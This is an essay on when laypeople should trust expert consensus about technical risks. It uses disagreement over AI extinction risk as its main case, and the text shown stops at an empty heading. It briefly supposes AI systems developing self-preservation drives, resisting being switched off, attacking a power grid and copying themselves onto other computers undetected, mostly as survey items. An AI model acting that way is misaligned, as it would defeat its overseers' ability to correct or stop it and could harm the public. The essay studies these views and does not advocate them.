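# When non-specialists should trust expert consensus on technical risks, and when they should not

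## The problem of judging experts from outside

People get most of their beliefs about technical matters from someone who knows the subject better. Philosophers call this deference, which means adopting an expert's view, wholly or in part, because the expert holds it rather than because one has checked the reasons. A patient defers to her doctor when she takes a tablet because the doctor expects it to lower her blood pressure. Social epistemology, the branch of the theory of knowledge that deals with what people learn from one another, studies when such trust is reasonable. The question matters in practice when the subject is a danger, because people can be harmed by trusting the wrong expert or distrusting the right one.

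In September 2026, an airline passenger may board without looking at the wing, while a newspaper reader learns that specialists disagree about whether artificial intelligence could kill everyone. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (CityNews, 2026) quoted Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on the Frontier Risk Council of the rival company OpenAI, saying that such arguments "don't really hold water".

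A plane passenger cannot tell a sound wing spar from a cracked one, and a non-specialist reading an argument about the behaviour of future AI systems cannot tell whether it is a good one. Yet almost everyone would call the passenger sensible for trusting the experts, while it is much less clear what the reader ought to think. What justifies the passenger's trust, and what should the reader do?

### Why people cannot avoid deferring

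One answer is that both should stop trusting and find out for themselves, but the time this would take counts against it. The ideal is an old one: the Royal Society of London, which dates from 1660, took as its motto *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take no one's word for it" (*Social Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, estimated that reading all of Wikipedia would take about 287,000 hours, or just under 33 years without a break for sleep. Checking it would take far longer.

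The standard philosophical treatment is Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of the carburettor, that his irregular heartbeat has a particular medical name. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Instead, he has a different kind of reason, in which one person, B, has good reasons to believe that another person, A, has good reasons to believe the claim. B's reasons concern A's inquiry and competence rather than the claim itself.

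A layman may depend on experts because he has not done the research, or because he lacks the training to do it or the talent to acquire that training. Even when someone shows him the evidence, he may be unable to weigh it or even understand it. Hardwig, who had struggled with first-year calculus, concluded that he might never be able to obtain the evidence for his belief in relativity, however long he worked at it.

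Experts are in the same position outside their own speciality. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then measured some 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. A novice in a field is someone who cannot judge its questions by the technical evidence, and this includes experts from other fields.

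Hardwig argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, a conclusion he expects many philosophers to dislike. If a belief were rational only when its holder had checked it, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, which he considers absurd. But he allows that a layman may reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving way to pressure from the profession. Such suspicions matter more to laymen than to the expert's colleagues, who can test the expert's arguments instead of having to accept them.

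Later philosophers have mostly accepted that laypeople depend on experts, but disputed Hardwig's claim that they believe without evidence. Almassi rejects that claim in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, and Worsnip argues in *Deference to Experts* that a reliable person's word for a claim is itself evidence for it in a perfectly good sense. This correction is useful to a novice because evidence varies in strength. She can ask how strong a particular expert's word is as evidence, even before deciding whether it should replace her own judgement or only outweigh it.

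### Why finding the right expert is hard

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Non-specialists still face this problem. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, defines experts as people who have far greater capacities or far more evidence than others in some domain, and are therefore significantly more reliable on its questions. But a novice cannot observe that reliability directly. Hardwig grants that a layman who asks the right questions might expose a few obvious quacks, but to confirm a suspicion that his doctor is incompetent, he would generally have to know what doctors know. He can ask other doctors, and often should, but then he is relying on their expertise.

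Worsnip describes a dilemma about whom to count as an expert. If "expert" means anyone with public standing as an authority, novices can easily find experts, but some of them will be misinformed, biased or dishonest. If it means only people who really are reliable, "defer to experts" is sound advice, but novices do not know how to follow it. As a compromise, he tentatively suggests treating people with public standing as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable.

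In everyday life, people mostly rely on a default of this sort. An earlier version of the encyclopedia entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001), gives the example of a traveller who hears her departure gate announced. She has gathered no evidence about the announcer, but surely she may believe the announcement. Goldman's *Experts* (2001), the starting point for most later work on this problem, leaves open whether such a default is basic or rests on experience, and focuses more on how easily it fails. In one example, someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed believes a voice describing the passing traffic, then opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

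Accepting expert claims by default also fails when two experts contradict each other, because nobody can accept both claims. The newspaper reader faces this problem. The passenger is in an easier position because no engineer is telling her that the plane is unsafe. She also has a better reason for trust than a default, since a very large number of earlier flights have landed safely.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

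Goldman calls the reader's situation the novice/2-expert problem. He asks whether a person who remains a novice can have good grounds for believing one supposed expert over another. A physicist can use her own opinions about physics to judge another physicist, but a novice has no opinions on the subject that she trusts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use instead, and does not claim that the list is complete.

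The most obvious evidence for an outsider to consider is the experts' arguments. Goldman separates esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can assess, from exoteric ones, which outsiders can assess too. Much of any expert argument is esoteric, so a novice can rarely accept the conclusion on the strength of the premises. But she can still see whether one side rebuts every point while the other leaves its opponent's points unanswered, which is some indication of who knows more. However, a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can create the same impression. Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that the indication has substantial weight, since a quack may perform as well as a competent specialist, or better. This seems right for a televised debate, but a written exchange over several years probably gives a novice a little more evidence, because anyone can see which objections were never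 answered.

A non-specialist can also look at how many experts agree. A consensus is agreement among a large majority of the relevant experts on a claim, such as climate scientists' agreement that human emissions of carbon dioxide are a significant cause of climate change. The number who agree can mislead when the experts lack independence, which is the degree to which they reach their views from separate evidence and reasoning, so that their errors are not shared. Two doctors are largely independent if each orders their own blood test, but not if one copies the diagnosis from the other's notes. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that the agreement of a thousand followers is no further evidence that he is right. The same is true of a colleague who agrees with the guru only 80 percent of the time, if she is equally likely to agree when he is right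 and when he is wrong.

The next source is appraisals by third parties, such as degrees, professional licences, posts and the opinions of other specialists. These also rest on agreement. Examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and accepted the basic claims that the examiners themselves accept, so if a whole profession is mistaken, its diplomas are little evidence of expertise. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt, despite the importance they attached to credentials. Qualifications can also become less reliable over time. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

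Information about interests and biases is often easier for an outsider to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who knows only that one of two experts has something to gain has a reason to prefer the other. This information is less useful when all or most members of a field share the same bias, because the novice then has no contrast to notice. Grundmann adds that a lack of bias does not make anyone competent, since people who know nothing about a subject can be impartial.

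Goldman thinks the best source of evidence may be the track record of an expert or a field, meaning how often past claims have turned out right. Novices can use this record without expert knowledge when a statement that was once esoteric, so that only specialists could assess it, has become exoteric, so that anyone can. In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Similarly, a person who could not have diagnosed a broken air conditioner can tell whether it works after a repair. A few experts with proven records can also support trust in others whom they have trained or vouched for. However, track records are often missing or inaccessible. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right, and Grundmann points out that many disciplines make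 few predictions that a layperson could check.

A track record is useful only if experts get prompt, clear feedback on whether their judgements were right. A weather forecaster gets it the next day, but an engineer who certifies that a waste store will stay sealed for ten thousand years never does. If experts state probabilities, a long enough record also shows how well calibrated they are, meaning how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain, it rains about one time in ten. No such record exists for human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of modern AI, called a 10 percent chance of it not unreasonable and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

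Goldman and Grundmann disagree about which source of evidence should support the others. Goldman starts with proven track records and uses them to justify trust in a wider group of experts. Grundmann thinks track records are too rare for that and prefers agreement, but he sees a circularity in it, since a novice must already know who the experts are to count those on each side. His solution is to let her treat members of the scientific community as experts until she learns that the community has stopped working properly, as happened under Lysenkoism, the state-backed doctrine that displaced genetics in the Soviet Union. The two positions are closer than they look, because a scientific community deserves this trust only if its members find and correct their mistakes, which requires some way of learning that they have made them.

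### Believing an expert and acting on the advice

Deference, as defined above, concerns what to believe. Deciding what to do is a separate question that lies partly outside the expert's field. Worsnip gives the example of an epidemiologist who knows how COVID-19 spreads. Her training does not settle how to balance the risk of infection against the effects of isolation on mental health or the disruption of a child's schooling. If she claims special authority on that question, she commits what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. A citizen can therefore accept every figure she gives and reject her recommendation without inconsistency.

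People can also act on a warning without believing it. An office manager who receives a bomb threat may be nearly certain that it is a hoax and still clear the building, because an evacuation takes an hour and a bomb could kill many people.

The distinction becomes pressing when experts disagree. Hardwig advises the layman to suspend belief where he can, and Worsnip reports a similar view from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who reasons that if specialists have not found the answer, an amateur has even less chance. This is hard to fault as advice about belief, but nobody can suspend action in the same way. A patient with two conflicting diagnoses who does nothing has in effect decided against treatment, at least for now. Similarly, the newspaper reader can withhold judgement on whether AI could kill everyone, but if she votes, she will be supporting some policy on it, even if only the existing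 one. Hardwig calls the practical problem of finding the best experts "often excruciating" and sets it aside.

### The order of the checks

Goldman does not say in what order to use his sources of evidence, but for a novice assessing a claim about a technical risk, some questions depend on the answers to others. It makes sense to ask first who is expert on the exact question, since physicists are novices in physiology even when they agree about it. The next question is whether people in the field can find out when they are wrong, because long experience without feedback need not improve their judgement. It is worth working out how much the experts' agreement proves only after that, since a large majority who never learn of their errors may simply share them. Conflicts of interest, meaning gains or losses that depend on which answer the expert gives, are best considered last. They are a reason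 to give an expert's word less weight, but they cannot show that the answer is false. A novice who starts with them will find grounds to dismiss almost anyone, since most experts earn their living from the field they are judging.

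## Finding out who is expert on the question asked

Answering what seems to be a single question may take several kinds of expert. Epidemiologists recommended the COVID-19 lockdowns, but *What do experts know*, an April 2020 essay, pointed out that they are not experts on all of a lockdown's health and economic effects.

A novice can also split "Is advanced AI safe to build?" into questions about how AI systems work, what future systems will be able to do, how likely they are to cause a particular harm, and which risks are acceptable. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the points of disagreement in arguments about extinction from AI. About 37 percent concerned causal models, meaning beliefs about what would lead to what, while 25 percent concerned forecasts, 19 percent matters of fact, 16 percent values, and 3 percent definitions. Someone who knows how to train an AI model has an advantage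 on only some of these points.

### Who knows most about each part

Machine-learning researchers, who develop the methods by which computers learn from data, know most about how AI systems work in general. Staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, are usually the best source on their own company's new models, because they know details the company has not published.

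These employees are also likely to learn first what the next systems can do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about AI that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release such models, half expected them to be kept for internal use and a fifth expected public release. If companies do keep them internal, outsiders will often be judging older systems than the ones insiders use.

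Yet someone who sees the next model early does not necessarily know where the technology will be in ten years. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical than company researchers that automated research would lead to explosive growth. That dispute depends partly on whether research runs into diminishing returns, which economists also study. Whether companies will release their models publicly is partly a question of finance. One interviewee, a startup founder, thought that researchers overrated the chance that companies would keep models secret, since companies must show investors growing revenue.

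Estimating the likelihood of harm takes even more kinds of knowledge. Suppose the harm is an AI system shutting down a power grid. Safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, know most about whether a system might attempt this without being told to. Security specialists know how hard it would be to break into the grid's computers, and accident specialists know how backup systems fail together. Forecasters, who practise estimating the probability of future events, may be best at combining this knowledge into one estimate, but they depend on the other groups to supply it.

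The harm and the period also need to be stated exactly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over several anonymous rounds, letting them see one another's answers and revise their own. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years from AI with dangerous capabilities, if companies and governments took no new measures. But a financial loss above $100 billion counted as catastrophic, as did more than a million deaths, so the figure is not the chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe such figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The period can matter just as much. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics of AI risk see a real chance of catastrophe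 within the next thousand years.

The answer can also vary with the kind of specialist. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of researchers in AI safety and ethics, found that governance researchers rated a set of AI risks as more imminent than technical researchers did. A novice who reads that "AI safety experts" think a danger is imminent should find out what kind of experts they are.

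Some parts of the question may have no experts. Grundmann argues that an expert must be competent as well as better than most people. His example is the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert on personality because nobody can judge personality from the shape of a skull. Safety researchers and forecasters have thought about human extinction more than other people have, but they may be unable to estimate its probability reliably.

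Technical experts have no special authority on how much risk of disaster people should accept in return for better medicines or higher incomes, just as Worsnip's epidemiologist had none on how to weigh infection against lost schooling. The public has a strong claim to decide how much risk to accept, since it would bear much of the harm. The panel that Saeri and colleagues consulted rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for addressing those risks.

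### Experts who judge outside their field

Experts often answer parts of a question that require expertise they don't have. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold, and when researchers found no such effects, he accused the medical establishment of fraud. His prizes were a good reason to trust him about chemistry but not about medical treatments.

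Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which may be very narrow. By his test, an expert in a field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Someone who passes judgement while lacking either is trespassing. A novice can make some use of this test without understanding the answer, by asking what evidence the question requires and whether the supposed expert has worked with it.

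Many questions call for evidence or skills from more than one field. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. He argues that an expert from one field who recognises that a question is hybridized should become less confident in her answer, unless she has a good defence. One defence is a reason to think that the other field has nothing useful to contribute, as he believes about astrology. Another is that her own evidence might settle the question, although it would then be odd for other specialists to keep arguing about it.

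She might also claim that her skills carry over. Ballantyne expects to hear this defence often, and he cites psychological research that counts against it. Skills do carry over between very similar tasks. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys who had been taught how water bends light adjusted faster than others when an underwater target moved to a new depth. But in a 1985 study, Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn in the street could not solve similar problems on paper. An expert whose skills have carried over should be able to point to successes in the new field, and trespassers usually have none.

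By this standard, nearly everyone who confidently answers "Is advanced AI safe to build?" is going beyond their expertise. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who gave the warning, works on AI safety, but the chance of extinction also depends on how governments respond and how well people can defend themselves. Guerrero-Saade, who dismissed such warnings, works on cybersecurity, which helps him judge whether an AI system could take over other computers, but not whether it would develop a reason to do so.

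This test does not work for a new question, because there is no settled field whose members could be the proper experts. The economist Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, objects that Ballantyne never explains who decides who is trespassing. In practice, a community whose members recognise one another as experts decides, and Smith thinks such a community may be "squatting" on a subject it does not understand. His example is a school of macroeconomists who won Nobel Prizes although, in his view, their models bore little resemblance to reality. He also points out that outsiders are sometimes right, as the journalist Zeynep Tufekci was when she challenged official advice on masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

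Smith's objection is a good reason not to judge people by their job titles, but it doesn't refute the test of evidence and skills. Levy and Varley, who take a middle position in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided that the trespasser knows whom to defer to and how. Ballantyne suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests working with a colleague from the other field who can check the answer.

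An expert can also stay within her field by making a conditional claim. A security specialist might say that if an AI system could copy itself onto other computers, current defences would not find it, and leave others to judge whether a system could do that. Non-specialists have more reason to trust her on this narrower claim than on whether AI will kill everyone.

### Field's survey of AI experts

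An outsider might assume that machine-learning researchers and AI safety researchers know each other's subjects, since both study AI. Field (2025) tested this assumption with a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students and a group of safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table gives the percentage who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

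| Concept | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33 | 30 |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58 | 63 |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63 | 70 |
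| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77 | 80 |
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which computers learn from data | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2 | 0 |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43 | 26 |
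| Markov random fields | A way to model how many variables depend on one another | 41 | 44 |

In Field's results, 21 percent of respondents knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it. The table shows that 37 percent knew at least a little, so at least that many had heard of it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent "had heard of" it, which makes the experts look more ignorant than they were. It is still striking that nearly two-thirds knew next to nothing about an idea central to many arguments that AI could cause extinction.

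People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the survey, 51 percent of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. Around two-fifths also knew little or nothing about two of the machine-learning concepts, so some of the gap may reflect how specialised researchers are.

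Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on objections that AI experts had raised in earlier interviews. The answers fell into two clusters. In the first, which Field calls seeing AI as a controllable tool, people who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI. In the second, seeing AI as an uncontrollable agent, people who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These are correlations between answers, and many respondents may hold some beliefs from each cluster.

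The groups differed more on some statements than on others. The next table gives their average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
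| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

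Safety researchers and machine-learning academics nearly agree about self-preservation drives but disagree widely about whether people could switch the system off. The answer to the second question depends partly on computer security and how organisations behave in an emergency, so neither group is obviously the best judge of it.

The sample is too small and too selective to settle much. Only about 10 percent of those invited responded, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey, and the shares Field reports for each profession fit a total of 86 people rather than 111. The averages for safety researchers are consistent with a group of just seven. Most of them came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey.

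### Why familiarity and concern go together

Field found that people who knew least about safety concepts were the least worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from disagreement with it. Equally, people who are already worried may choose to read about safety and learn the vocabulary that way.

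The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only -0.23, although Field concludes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern. Familiarity with the concept therefore accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. In a sample this small, a few safety researchers with extreme answers to both questions could produce much of that correlation.

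If ignorance lowers concern, teaching people about the arguments should raise it. Field tested this by randomly giving each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is evidence against a large effect from a few minutes' reading, but it does not show what months of study might do.

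Longer conversations may do more. Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers on the risks of advanced AI. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51 percent of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The effect may have been stronger among people new to the subject. But these are self-reports, and a lasting effect does not necessarily mean greater concern. The same analysis found that researchers who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments, which fits either explanation.

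Both explanations are probably partly true. To separate them, someone would have to record what students believe before they choose a speciality, then follow them for several years. Field asked only about current beliefs. Until there is such a study, a novice should not dismiss sceptical machine-learning researchers as uninformed, or treat safety researchers' greater concern as purely the result of what they have learned.

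### Who chooses to enter a field

The second explanation is an example of a general problem. People who spend years studying a danger tend to have believed in it beforehand, because few others would bother. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 students think AI is a serious danger. If half of those 100 and 1 percent of the other 900 become safety researchers, the new field has 59 members, about 85 percent of whom believe in the danger. The share of believers is that much higher than the 10 percent among the students before anyone in the field has done any research.

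*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, cites a survey in which 70 percent of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16 percent of all philosophers surveyed. Some of them may have been convinced by arguments that other philosophers have not studied, but many were probably believers before they chose the subject. Even perfectly rational people could sort themselves this way, because those who happen to see more evidence for an idea are more likely to work on it. A commenter objected that perfectly rational people who started from the same assumptions would come to agree. The author replied that they would have to share every belief faster than they formed new ones.

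Audiences are also self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who attended a Harvard event on the subject had a median estimate of extinction risk of around 50 percent before it began. The median was 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Differences in wording and timing may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

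Selection also affects the people who build a technology. An engineer who thought AI was a dead end would be unlikely to join a frontier developer, so its staff's confidence in AI partly reflects who chose to work there. That confidence does not necessarily make them complacent about its risks. In Field's survey, safety researchers were more likely than either academics or industry staff to think that existing methods could produce AGI. Belief in the power of AI may lead some people to build it and others to warn about it, so the two groups' agreement on that point is weaker evidence than it seems.

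The selected people may still be right. Many engineers who study dam failures presumably believed, correctly, that dams could fail before they started studying them. Selection mainly weakens a field's agreement as evidence for its founding premise. Philosophers of religion are still the people to ask about the content of a medieval argument for God's existence, even if their 70 percent agreement that God exists is weak evidence for that claim. Similarly, safety researchers' agreement about how a test of an AI model works should carry more weight than their agreement that the danger is real.

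To judge a field's founding premise, a novice can look to people in a neighbouring field who can follow the argument but chose their careers for other reasons. On string theory, these would be physicists who work on something else. On AI risk, they include the machine-learning academics in Field's sample, who were much less worried than the safety researchers but still mostly agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These neighbours are less likely to have been selected for believing the premise, but they are also less well informed, so a novice cannot simply take their side when they disagree with the specialists. She has better grounds for trusting a claim that both groups accept.

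She can also look for people who changed their minds after entering a field. A safety researcher who became less worried, or a developer's engineer who became more worried, has moved away from the belief that probably drew them to the work. But journalists like such stories, and she can learn little from a few well-known converts about how many people moved the other way. It would be more useful to know what everyone who entered the field in a given year believed then and believes now, including those who have since left.

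## Checking whether the field can find out when it is wrong

A field can still correct a belief that most of its members held before they joined, if events show them when they are wrong. An engineer who trusts a type of dam too much will sooner or later see one leak. Even without understanding the experts' theories, a non-specialist can often find out whether they get corrections like this.

### When experience produces skill

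In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick decisions were often excellent. They agreed on two conditions. The signs an expert can observe in their environment must be reliably related to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice in that environment, with quick and clear feedback.

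They reason that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition. A nurse can sense that a baby is seriously ill because she has seen many sick babies and recognises the signs, much as a child recognises a dog. Burning buildings often give early signs of collapse, so a fire captain can learn them. Share prices give no such signs, because traders have already acted on public information. An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. For example, a good poker player loses many hands, but her choices make money in the long run.

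Experts can meet one condition without the other. Firefighters know how fires usually spread, but hardly any have practised on a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

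Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already compared whole occupations. Researchers disagreed about how good experts were, he argued, partly because they had studied different ones: some had looked mainly at fields such as clinical psychology, others at fields such as physics. His list of occupations with good performance included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts were among those with poor performance. He traced the difference to features of their tasks, including these:

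| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| The decision is about things | The decision is about behaviour |
| The task repeats | Each case is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only subjective analysis |
| They can split the problem into parts | They cannot split it |

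Difficulty alone doesn't put a field in the right-hand column, since chess is very hard and people still master it. Fields can also move from right to left as they improve. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under conditions that can be specified.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein think such mixed skill is typical of experts. An auditor may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly, and a financial analyst who can tell whether a company will succeed may have no idea whether its shares are underpriced. A novice therefore needs to know what feedback experts get on the kind of judgement she is asking for.

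A non-specialist will learn little from how confident experts sound. People feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is thin and repetitive. Clear feedback on short-term judgements can also make professionals confident about long-term ones, where the feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

All this applies to intuition, but experts can also calculate. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse in 2130 will not live to see it, but she deserves trust because astronomers have tested the theory she uses many times.

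### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters make the same kind of judgement every day and soon learn whether it rained. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reports that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), Bickel and Kim tested a commercial forecaster. For 14 months from November 2004, they copied the channel's online forecasts and compared them with hourly rainfall records from nearby stations. The 169,163 forecasts covered 42 places in the United States and were made between zero and nine days ahead.

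Same-day forecasts of 40 percent or more were well calibrated, except those of 100 percent, but lower forecasts were much worse. The channel gave a 20 percent chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5 percent of those occasions. Bickel and Kim suspect that the software caused this. Forecasters changed a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of entering a probability, and a program then adjusted the probability to match. The program apparently treated all probabilities below 30 percent as roughly equivalent, since they all counted as dry.

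Bickel and Kim also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecaster's errors with those of someone who gives the average frequency of rain every day. A perfect forecaster scores 100 percent, and one who does no better than that baseline scores zero. The channel scored 35.9 percent for same-day forecasts, 16.1 percent three days ahead and 5.4 percent six days ahead. At eight days it scored minus 12 percent, so viewers would have done better to assume the usual chance of rain, about 21 percent. People rarely adjusted the computer's forecasts beyond six days, so those scores mostly measure the computer's skill.

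Quick feedback is evidently not enough if nobody uses it to correct the method. The channel kept issuing 20 percent forecasts even though thousands of dry days contradicted them. But outsiders could discover the error. Bickel, who worked in an industrial engineering department, and Kim found it with only a spreadsheet and public data.

### Tetlock's political experts

Political experts get much worse feedback. Someone who predicts that a regime will fall may wait years for the answer, and can then argue that it nearly fell. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested such experts for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic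 growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or higher. Some accounts count about 82,000 predictions, probably because they treat each outcome as a separate prediction.

Dan Gardner and Tetlock reported in Cato Unbound that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Simple rules often do well when the available evidence only weakly predicts the outcome. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between formulas and professionals, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas beat the professionals in 63, matched them in 65 and lost in 8.

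The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise* reports that, on one of Tetlock's two scales, the experts did worse than they would have by giving each outcome a one-third chance. This is less damning than it sounds because that scale measured calibration. Exactly one of the three outcomes always happens, so a third of all the outcomes come true, and someone who always answers "one in three" is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about politics. To show knowledge, a forecaster must also give higher probabilities to the outcomes that happen than to those that don't.

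Tetlock found two overlapping groups among his experts. Those he called hedgehogs tended to apply one big idea to everything, and their predictions were less accurate than random guessing. The foxes drew on many ideas and did somewhat better. The hedgehogs were also more sure of themselves. Without clear feedback to correct them, the more confident experts were less accurate on average.

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but argued on Econlib (2007) that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock had left out what he called "dumb questions", which experts would have answered correctly. He had also given the random guesser three sensible options, when someone who knew nothing might have guessed that the economy would grow by 400 percent. A reader of Caplan's earlier post on Econlib (2005) compared leaving out the easy questions to sports betting,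 where everyone knows the champions will beat a weak team, so people bet on whether they will win by more than the bookmakers' margin.

Caplan's objection seems right, and Tetlock's results are weak evidence of how much experts know overall, especially because predicting events is only part of expertise. An economist may know what a tariff does to prices without knowing whether the government will impose one. But the public often asks experts the hard questions, and the results still apply to those. The results also don't give a novice reason to trust her own hunches instead. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that experts are bad at forecasting, though still better than other people.

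### How little a clean record can prove

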